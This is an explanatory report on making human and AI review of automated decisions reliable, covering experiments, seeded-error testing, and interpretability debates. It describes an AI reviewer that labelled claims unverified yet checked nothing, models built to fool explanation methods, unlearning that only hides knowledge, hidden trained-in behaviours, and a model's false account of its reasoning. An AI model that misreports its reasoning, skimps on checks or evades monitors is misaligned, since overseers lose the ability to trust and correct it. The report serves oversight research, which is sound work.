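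Watching an agent also works best where mistakes show up quickly and people can reverse them, which is more often the case in software than in other work. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data. An agent that checks job applicants' references has no test suite to run, and if it emails the wrong person's employer, the recruiter can't take the message back.

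## Which changes make review more reliable?

Reviewers in the experiments and workplaces described so far often lacked evidence, time or feedback, or saw the machine's answer before forming their own. Most proposed remedies address one of these problems, and some are much better supported by research than others.

### Explanations

An obvious remedy is to show reviewers why the system gave its answer. A loan officer who reads "refused because of two late payments" might recognise that the reason is bad and that the decision is therefore bad too.

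Experiments published in 2021 gave little support to the idea that explaining an AI's outputs makes human review more reliable. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues had people work with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and didn't make the final answers more accurate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's estimates, while others also saw how it calculated them. People who saw the workings of a small model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

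*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a reviewer when it makes the answer easier to verify. For a single decision, the paper considers this more important than whether the explanation matches the model's actual computation. If a lender's system refuses an applicant and points to a payslip showing half the income on the form, the officer can check that in seconds. The explanation is useful even if the model never used the payslip. A list of a large model's weights would be accurate but wouldn't help the officer check the decision. Fok and Weld accept that accurate explanations may still teach people over time what a system is good at.

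*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on an AI's wrong answers only when checking an answer took less effort than doing the task alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people used AI suggestions to look for the shortest path through a network, and 210 used them to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced acceptance further.

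Even a useful explanation may not improve decisions. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias. Their decisions were no better on average, because recognising a bad recommendation and correcting it are separate skills.

Explanations are easy to display, which may be why they are so popular. But they can't make a forecast such as a 55% chance of default verifiable, and a plausible explanation may persuade a loan officer to accept a bad forecast.

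### Evidence that reviewers can look up

A system can also give reviewers the passages its answer depends on. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. If a debt collector sues and the debtor doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment without a trial. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it and another 10% should have led to a smaller award.

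One assistant, built on a language model, first picks out quotations from the case files. Software then searches for each quotation in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation with links to the remaining quotations. This prevents the assistant from inventing evidence, like the fabricated precedents that have appeared in court filings, but the assistant can still misread a genuine passage.

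The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The study's figures imply that they missed about 14 of 89 defects, compared with 22 for the other group, and wrongly found fault with sound paperwork about 77 times, compared with 144. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, so the assistant helped the debt collectors more than the debtors.

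The assistant helped most when the answer was hard to find in a long file. Students' accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the date of the last payment was documented and recent enough, but only from 90% to 91% on whether the collector had requested more than the original complaint did. Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The differences were one to three percentage points and could be due to chance, but people working with an AI usually do worse than whichever of the two is more accurate alone.

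The study didn't include a group that saw the recommendations without the quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed. The students also had up to ten minutes per case and a clear checklist. Even without the assistant, they rejected more defective cases than the court had. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests for judgment, though six had major defects. It might avoid some of those errors just by giving its staff a checklist and more time.

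### Nudges

A nudge changes what reviewers notice without restricting what they can decide. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one after finding that AI training had not protected doctors from bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

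Half the doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The second group also saw its accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red rating for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Three other language models produced the ratings, so the "nudge" was largely a second opinion from machines. Unlike a general warning, it gave the doctors information about which recommendations to doubt. But it would fail if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, because the light would then be green. Planted errors are a fairly easy test of this, since ChatGPT didn't make them. The doctors also received both parts of the nudge at once, so the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure helped.

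That figure could do harm if it is too optimistic, as it was for the doctors who were told that their failing heart-sound AI was 96% accurate. In Lijo's model of checking, a person who thinks drafts contain a tenth as many errors as they do loses about 34 minutes per draft, including the time spent later on missed errors. Someone who thinks drafts contain ten times as many errors as they do loses only about seven minutes. An operator who is unsure of a system's error rate should therefore give reviewers a pessimistic estimate.

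Simple warnings may also help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that, in three experiments in a medical setting, warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases.

### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing did not help the doctors in the heart-sound experiment, but it had worked in an earlier one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

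Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The researchers tested three ways of making others think first: they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Another group had no AI.

| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with immediate explanation | 56% | 8% |
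| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who were right when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve, because the figures imply that people lost about five points on the meals the AI got right, offsetting the gain on the meals it got wrong. Forcing would therefore be most useful where missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct output.

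Chance is unlikely to explain why the heart-sound experiment found no benefit from forcing. When the AI had failed completely, the experiment's results were compatible with a gain of at most a point or two, compared with 19 points in the meal experiment.

One possible reason is that people in the meal experiment could see the AI's mistake. The AI went wrong by overlooking an ingredient, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who stopped to think could see that, say, the rice on the plate was missing from the list. Doctors judging heart sounds had nothing comparable to check. There was also less overreliance to remove among the doctors. When the AI was always wrong, reviewers who saw its recommendation first still judged 65% of the heart sounds correctly, compared with 8% of the meals. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so this explanation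 is a conjecture.

Making reviewers think more doesn't help much if the available evidence can't settle the question. According to *AI Watchdog*, three methods of forcing more thought did not reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Cognitive forcing also takes time, and people dislike it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong answers. These designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

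An organisation might still want reviewers to record an answer before they see the system's output on a sample of cases. Comparing their first and final answers shows how often they abandoned a correct answer after seeing the output, which can't be determined from final decisions alone.

### Dividing the work by risk

Hospitals and lenders can spend more review time on the cases most likely to need it. The best test of this is MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial that compared AI support with the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

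Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. If that figure refers to the number of readings, about 12% of mammograms in the AI group were read twice.

The final results cover cancers diagnosed between screenings, within two years of a clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the other group (93 cases). The difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and it succeeded because the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more.

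Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. It was higher mainly because screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Without AI, some of the additional cancers might have appeared only after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. The trial doesn't show how many women benefited from an earlier diagnosis, but it gives strong evidence that radiologists could do much less reading without missing more cancers.

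The MASAI trial can't show whether the risk scores or the marks on the images improved the results, because the AI group had both. The arrangement also depends on accurate risk scores. In the comparison of software versions, the older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. With the older version, about one in eight of those cancers would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule. Software updates therefore change who gets a second reader, and a hospital needs to recheck the threshold after each one.

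If a lender has a score that identifies its riskiest decisions, it could assign two officers to review each one. It would also have to audit some of the other decisions, since errors among those scored as safe would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Seeded errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners immediately get a message that the threat was artificial if they flagged the bag, or that they missed it if they didn't. Managers learn each screener's catch rate, and screeners see threats often enough to keep expecting them, although real ones are extremely rare.

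Anthropic used the same method when it planted dangerous commands among the requests its testers had to approve. A lender could do so like this:

1. Take applications whose facts it has verified, corrupt one input, such as entering monthly income as annual income, and run the model again. Keep the cases where the recommendation changes from right to wrong.
2. Put the correct application and the wrong recommendation in an officer's normal queue. Do this for about one file in 100, and add some verified files with sound recommendations.
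3. Stop the result before it reaches an applicant, and tell the officer promptly what the file was.
4. Count how many seeded errors officers correct and how many sound recommendations they overturn.

A fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare model accidentally produced errors like those planted in files to test reviewers. Such a test should also include files without errors, because an officer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Litvak's test of AI reviewers did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell from its catch rates which system would be best to use.

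The lender also needs to seed enough errors to estimate the catch rate. If it plants 100 in a month and officers catch 44, the true catch rate is probably between 34% and 54%. With ten officers, each would see only ten seeded errors a month, so it would take about a year to learn much about any one officer's catch rate.

Testing reviewers with planted errors can make them look better than they are. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model added contradictions to scientific papers. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit smoothly into the surrounding text, and every AI review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. Results also depend on which errors the tester chooses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one system caught 53.3% of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 8.9% of errors in citations.

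The lender should therefore include real mistakes its model has made, and report the catch rate separately for each kind of error. It should tell officers that it runs such tests, but not which files are seeded. If managers use the results mainly to punish people, officers may start rejecting anything slightly unusual.

### Machine reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may not check the figures it is given. In Lijo's October 2026 experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and it could look up the true figures one at a time. It let errors through when its instructions made the drafting model sound more reliable than it was.

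Lijo first fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and 100% with all nine. When it could choose how many to make, it nearly always checked either nothing or everything. Whenever it looked up a figure that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so it missed only errors in figures it hadn't checked.

One version of the instructions told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafting model's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it described the record as unverified and then checked nothing. An operator would do better to require all nine lookups, though this would be less effective with a person, who can open nine documents without reading them properly.

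The smaller drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so having Sonnet review its work improved nothing. Doing so also cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

The larger risk is that the reviewer and the system it checks miss the same errors. Ghanem argues that buying the two models from different suppliers doesn't ensure independence, since both may have learned from the same public text and code. In one analysis that Ghanem cites, nine models wrote about 331,000 programs. At least 62% had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same kinds of mistake. Another study found that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike.

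Ghanem divides a reviewer's miss rate on the first model's own errors by the miss rate on planted errors. If a reviewer misses 60% of the model's own errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would indicate that the reviewer is independent of the model. People can fail this test too, because someone who reads the model's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

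Ordinary software avoids the problem for the errors it covers, because a calculation doesn't depend on what either model learned. AI reviewers can use it too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, an AI coding agent caught 91.1% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers, partly by writing and running small programs to check the figures. A lender should use such software wherever an exact check is possible, then use an AI reviewer with access to the original documents, and leave the rest to its officers.

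### Testing a checkpoint before relying on it

The evidence for all these remedies comes from particular tasks and people, so an organisation can't assume that any of them will work in its own review process. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Walter proposed that the law should require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. The simplest version compares the outcomes of reviewed decisions with what would have happened without the reviewer. The final Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

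Such a test can show that human review does harm. Walter cites a study of American judges who often overruled an algorithm's recommendations. If the judges had followed the recommendations, they would have sent considerably fewer people to jail or prison without making the public less safe.

A lender can run most of this test without letting its model reject any applicants. It saves each original recommendation, has independent experts judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's recommendation or the officer's decision, and compares both with the experts' judgments. It hides the recommendation from officers in another random sample to measure how they perform unaided. The experts may be wrong about who will repay, but they can identify decisions that rest on a misreading of the file or break the lender's rules.

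The lender should choose what to measure based on the officer's role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results than either the person or the AI could alone. An officer might do one of these well and another badly.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model error rate | Expert audit of a random sample | It rises after an update or a change in applicants |
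| Catch rate | Seeded errors, and real errors found in audits | It is much lower for real errors than for seeded ones |
| False override rate | Sound files in the queue, and an audit of overrides | It exceeds the break-even rate for that model |
| Time per file | Computer records | It is too short for anyone to read the file |
| Accuracy without the AI | Random files with the recommendation hidden | It falls over the years |
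| Harm from the remaining errors | Complaints, appeals and follow-up of past cases | A few kinds of error cause most of the harm |

None of these figures is enough alone. Officers with a high catch rate can still make decisions worse if they also make many false overrides, and a long review time may only mean that the officer was interrupted. The lender should repeat the measurements whenever the model, the applicants or the officers' workload changes, and share the results with the officers. In an experiment that Walter helped run, feedback on past decisions improved people's performance, while explanations of the algorithm did not.

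Walter's brief says the law should limit or prohibit human oversight at a checkpoint that still fails its test after improvements. An article in The Parliament Magazine also proposes testing oversight, but it goes further by asking for randomised trials, and it concludes that nobody should use a system in its current form if people can't prevent its biases. Each conclusion is right for a different kind of system. If a model is safe enough by itself and reviewers make its decisions worse, the lender should remove the reviewers and give applicants the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. If the model is acceptable only because reviewers are supposed to catch its errors, and they fail to do so, the lender should stop using it.

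## What does output review miss, and can interpretability supply it?

Even if the lender's officers have time, evidence and authority, catch most seeded errors, and rarely overturn a sound decision, they will still miss some of the model's faults. The file they review would look the same whether or not those faults existed.

### Faults that no single file reveals

A model can reach a correct output through reasoning that later stops working. Suppose it has learned that customers of one particular bank rarely default, because that bank used to open accounts only for people with steady jobs. The model rates such a customer as low-risk, the officer agrees, and the borrower repays. Then the bank starts accepting everyone, and the same reasoning begins to produce bad loans. The X-ray model that recognised the hospital had this kind of fault. A reviewer's catch rate doesn't reveal it, because that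 rate counts only wrong outputs.

Testing the model on data from elsewhere can show that its decisions rest on a fragile reason, but only if the reason already fails in that data. The lender has no data yet from the year when the bank will change its policy.

Unfair treatment can also be invisible in individual files. Suppose 1,000 people apply from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, with equally good finances (all figures invented):

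| Applicants approved | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly sound | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| Borderline | 140 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Clearly unsound | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Everyone | 740 of 1,000 | 680 of 1,000 |

The model refuses 60% of borderline applicants from the south and 30% from the north. Yet an officer who reviews any one of these 120 refusals of southern applicants has no reason to overturn it, since refusing a borderline applicant is defensible.

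If 20 officers share the work, each sees about ten borderline files from each side of the city, with perhaps three refusals from one side and six from the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so even an officer who kept count would learn little. Across all 400 borderline files, the gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

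The lender can find this gap without examining the model's internals. It needs the decisions, the districts, and an agreed measure of each application's strength, which people will argue about. If the lender compares all applicants, the gap shrinks to six points, and the lender can suggest that southerners were slightly weaker candidates. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group. Outside home loans, US rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses.

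Statistics can also reveal that a model has gone out of date. Suppose rents rise, and borrowers to whom the model gives an 8% chance of default start defaulting 12% of the time. An officer with 50 such borrowers would expect four defaults and see about six, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the lender would expect 80 and see about 120, well outside the range that chance would usually produce (63 to 97). But the lender has to wait for the loans to go bad. In the meantime, it can watch for changes in applicants' rents and incomes, which would show that the model is scoring people unlike those it was trained on, though not that its scores are wrong.

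Wrong refusals are harder to find than wrong approvals, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, it finds out how those 7,000 loans turned out, but its records would look the same whether 300 or 2,500 of the other 3,000 applicants would have repaid. Retraining the model only on approved borrowers doesn't help, because it adds no information about the kinds of people the lender always refuses.

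One way around this is to compare officers who differ in strictness. Suppose files go to officers at random. A strict officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them default. A lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000, and 60 default. If the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one did, the extra 200 borrowers account for the extra 30 defaults, so 85% of the people whom only the lenient officer would approve repay their loans. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, used differences between New York judges in a similar way.

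The method gives no information about people whom every officer refuses. To learn about them, the lender would have to lend to some of them anyway. If it approved 100 at random and 60 repaid, it could conclude that between 50% and 70% of such people would repay, but it would have made 40 bad loans. That might be worth it for small loans, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to learn how many would return to court.

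Finally, some outputs are beyond the reviewer's competence. A fraud model might score a customer on two years of card payments, using patterns that no officer could weigh by eye, so the officer can judge only whether the score looks typical. Monitoring works if the right answers eventually turn up, as they do when customers report fraud. If they don't, the lender can't even measure the problem with seeded errors, because testers can plant only errors they know to be wrong.

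Monitoring therefore handles unequal treatment and drift fairly well. But it gives little advance warning that a model is relying on a fragile reason, and it doesn't help with answers that nobody can grade. Seeing inside the model ought to be most useful for these last two problems.

### Models short enough to read

The most direct way to know why a model made a decision is to use a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin argued for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019).

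One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, and it draws on a questionnaire with more than 130 items. Using records from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues had a program search for short lists of rules, and it found one that predicted arrests about as well. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

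- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. Anyone can see that they count being a young man against a defendant, and can argue about whether a court should do that. Defendants scored by COMPAS can't argue about this because they don't know the formula.

A 2018 FICO competition provides similar evidence from credit. Entrants were asked to explain black-box models, using data on people who had applied to borrow against their homes. Rudin's team tested models ranging from simple linear ones to deep neural networks. The accuracy of these models differed by less than one percentage point, which was within the sampling error (Rudin and Joanna Radin, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, 2019).

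Rudin explains such results by noting that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, as the CFPB's examiners found with credit cards. If the set of models that fit well is large, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

How far this extends is disputed. Unlike a late payment, a single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, so no short list of rules about pixels will detect pneumonia. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which makes them partly interpretable, but nobody has an interpretable equivalent of a large language model. Even in lending, an accuracy difference of just under one percentage point could mean nearly 100 more correct decisions in 10,000, and a lender could reasonably want that gain if the difference were real. Rudin also accepts that a good interpretable model can take a lot of computing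 and expert work to build.

For data like a lender's, though, anyone who wants to use a black box should have to justify it. Rudin suggests a rule against using one for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A lender can test this by building both models and comparing them on its past borrowers.

A readable model would help with the bank whose customers rarely default, because the formula would include a weight for that bank and somebody might ask why. It would help less with the unequal treatment of the south, because the formula might not include districts but still use several inputs that are more common there. Someone reading the formula could easily miss the unequal treatment, while a count of approvals would reveal it.

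### Explanations that don't match the model

Lenders that keep a black box often add a post hoc explanation. Rudin objects that such an explanation has to be wrong some of the time. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and the lender could use the explanation instead.

Suppose the black box refuses applicants mainly because of their postcodes. An engineer approximates it with a simple formula based on income, which matches its decisions for 900 of 1,000 applicants because people in the refused postcodes tend to earn less. The formula gets the other 100 decisions wrong, but the 900 matches are a worse problem. In those cases the formula predicts the right decision but gives income as the reason instead of postcode, so checking how often it agrees with the black box won't reveal the mistake.

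Another popular method, LIME, changes an applicant's details slightly many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Some of the altered applicants could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by building classifiers that discriminated by race or sex on real people's data but used a harmless feature when an input looked artificial. The explanation methods then often attributed the decisions to the harmless feature. Few lenders would cheat this way, but a model that wasn't designed to deceive can also behave oddly on impossible applicants, and then the explanation partly describes decisions that no real applicant will face.

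A language model can explain its answer in words, but the explanation may be false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, so a reviewer would have accepted both. The researchers could tell that the explanation was false only because they had examined the model's internal steps.

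### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a trained network and tries to reverse-engineer it into parts that people can understand. The natural parts to start with are the network's units, called neurons. A neuron "fires" when its value is far from zero. If one fired for every dog and for nothing else, researchers could label it "dog" and move on to the next.

Early results were discouraging. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things polysemantic.

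The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", and 1 and 3 mean "chair". A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, so they could represent thousands of concepts instead of a hundred. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that this can cause confusion. If 3 and 4 mean "river", a picture of a cat by a river makes all four neurons fire, including the pair for "chair", even though there is no chair. This matters less if the concepts rarely occur together.

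Superposition would make neurons very hard for an observer to interpret, because neuron 1 firing would mean only that one of 99 unrelated concepts might be present. Researchers therefore trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to translate the neurons' activity into a longer list of clearer "features". This method looked promising in 2023, but different teams got different lists from the same model, and features that seemed precise turned out to be vague.

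In 2023 Cammarata and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variation in when a neuron fired.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On October 15, 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. In this reading, the neuron for cats and cars detects V shapes, which both have. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

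InceptionV1 also had an ordinary design problem that made its later layers hard to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but didn't combine unrelated concepts.

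The essay's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits examined "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's value, which can have different functions. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that still look polysemantic got that way by extending from one feature to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

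The jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Both the models and the tests differ. The old test checked whether a short description predicted when a neuron would fire, while the new one checks whether a neuron has one main job, which is partly a matter of judgement. Cammarata says the share depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many of a neuron's weaker firings the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. The closest comparison is for GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times, though this figure also comes from a different test.

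Goodfire's technical follow-up set harder tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each word or part of a word, this model uses only some of its many blocks of neurons, which engineers call experts. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the firings in those experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

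- A second AI model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong firings with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- Agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

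This is much better evidence than a person's impression that a neuron makes sense. The 95% still somewhat overstates how accurate the descriptions are, because random text is easy to distinguish from text that fires the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right for 95% of the passages that fire it and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the description would correctly match 95 and wrongly match about 5,000. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

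Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and both times it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

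Model size is a more awkward problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. If 2% to 4% of the largest model's needed neurons were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of another model, each token would depend on about 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons. The same group plans to test the 90% claim itself but hasn't yet published the results.

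### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Hindustan Times reports Nanda's other worry, that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. This objection would hold even if every label were right. A neuron for pointed objects sounds harmless, but when it fires together with a neuron for socks, the two could be part of a plan to take over the world.

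The lender's model could have a more ordinary version of the same problem. Suppose one neuron detects late payments and another detects addresses in the south of the city. If the network lowers the score sharply only when both fire, late payments hurt applicants from the south more than applicants from the north. A reviewer couldn't learn this from the neurons' labels, even though each neuron detects only one thing.

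Cammarata could answer that researchers should study how neurons connect as well as what each one does, as the essay recommends. If a third neuron fires for "late payer in the south", they can find it and label it too. But the combination may not have its own neuron, because thousands of neurons could each contribute a little to the effect. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons had something to do with the fact. And 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs surely don't matter, but researchers would still have to find the ones that do.

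Cammarata hopes that each neuron researchers explain will limit what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so that explaining the whole network may turn out easier than explaining a chosen part. The essay calls the larger version of this hope highly speculative. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

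The 90% and 0.01% figures probably measure different things, since a person can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still be unable to say why the model produced a particular answer. An applicant or a loan officer needs to know why, and on that question Nanda has the stronger argument so far. Cammarata has made it more likely that researchers can make progress by studying neurons directly. That matters a good deal for the field, but it doesn't yet give the lender a reason to state in a refusal letter.

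### Using partial understanding alongside review

By July 2025, Nanda had given up on fully reverse-engineering models, but told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that partial understanding from interpretability could still help if other techniques filled the gaps. Wiblin summarized the target as understanding 90% of a model's concepts, 90% of the time.

If monitoring misses a concept on one decision in ten, it will probably detect it on the next, but if the concept is among the 10% that the tools can't detect at all, monitoring will miss it every time. Output review could still catch the fault, but only if the concept leads to decisions that look wrong or to a pattern in the statistics.

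There is already some evidence that internal tools help find knowledge that output tests miss. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it fails questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that examining neurons helped show how. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have passed these models. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through extra training.

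Neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at the more routine job of detecting harmful text. So a lender that knows what fault it is looking for and has plenty of examples may be better served by ordinary statistical tools. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, expects most of interpretability's value to come from overseeing a model's thinking where suitable data are lacking, and only about 35% from discovering problems that nobody anticipated.

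Anticipating trouble in new situations is harder. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that this was one of interpretability's original aims. Researchers label a neuron by studying the text that makes it fire, so they can miss its rare uses. Tigges and colleagues happened to find that a neuron for Colorado occasionally has a separate role related to tornadoes. A neuron in a loan model could likewise encode a fragile reason, even if its label was correct for every applicant so far.

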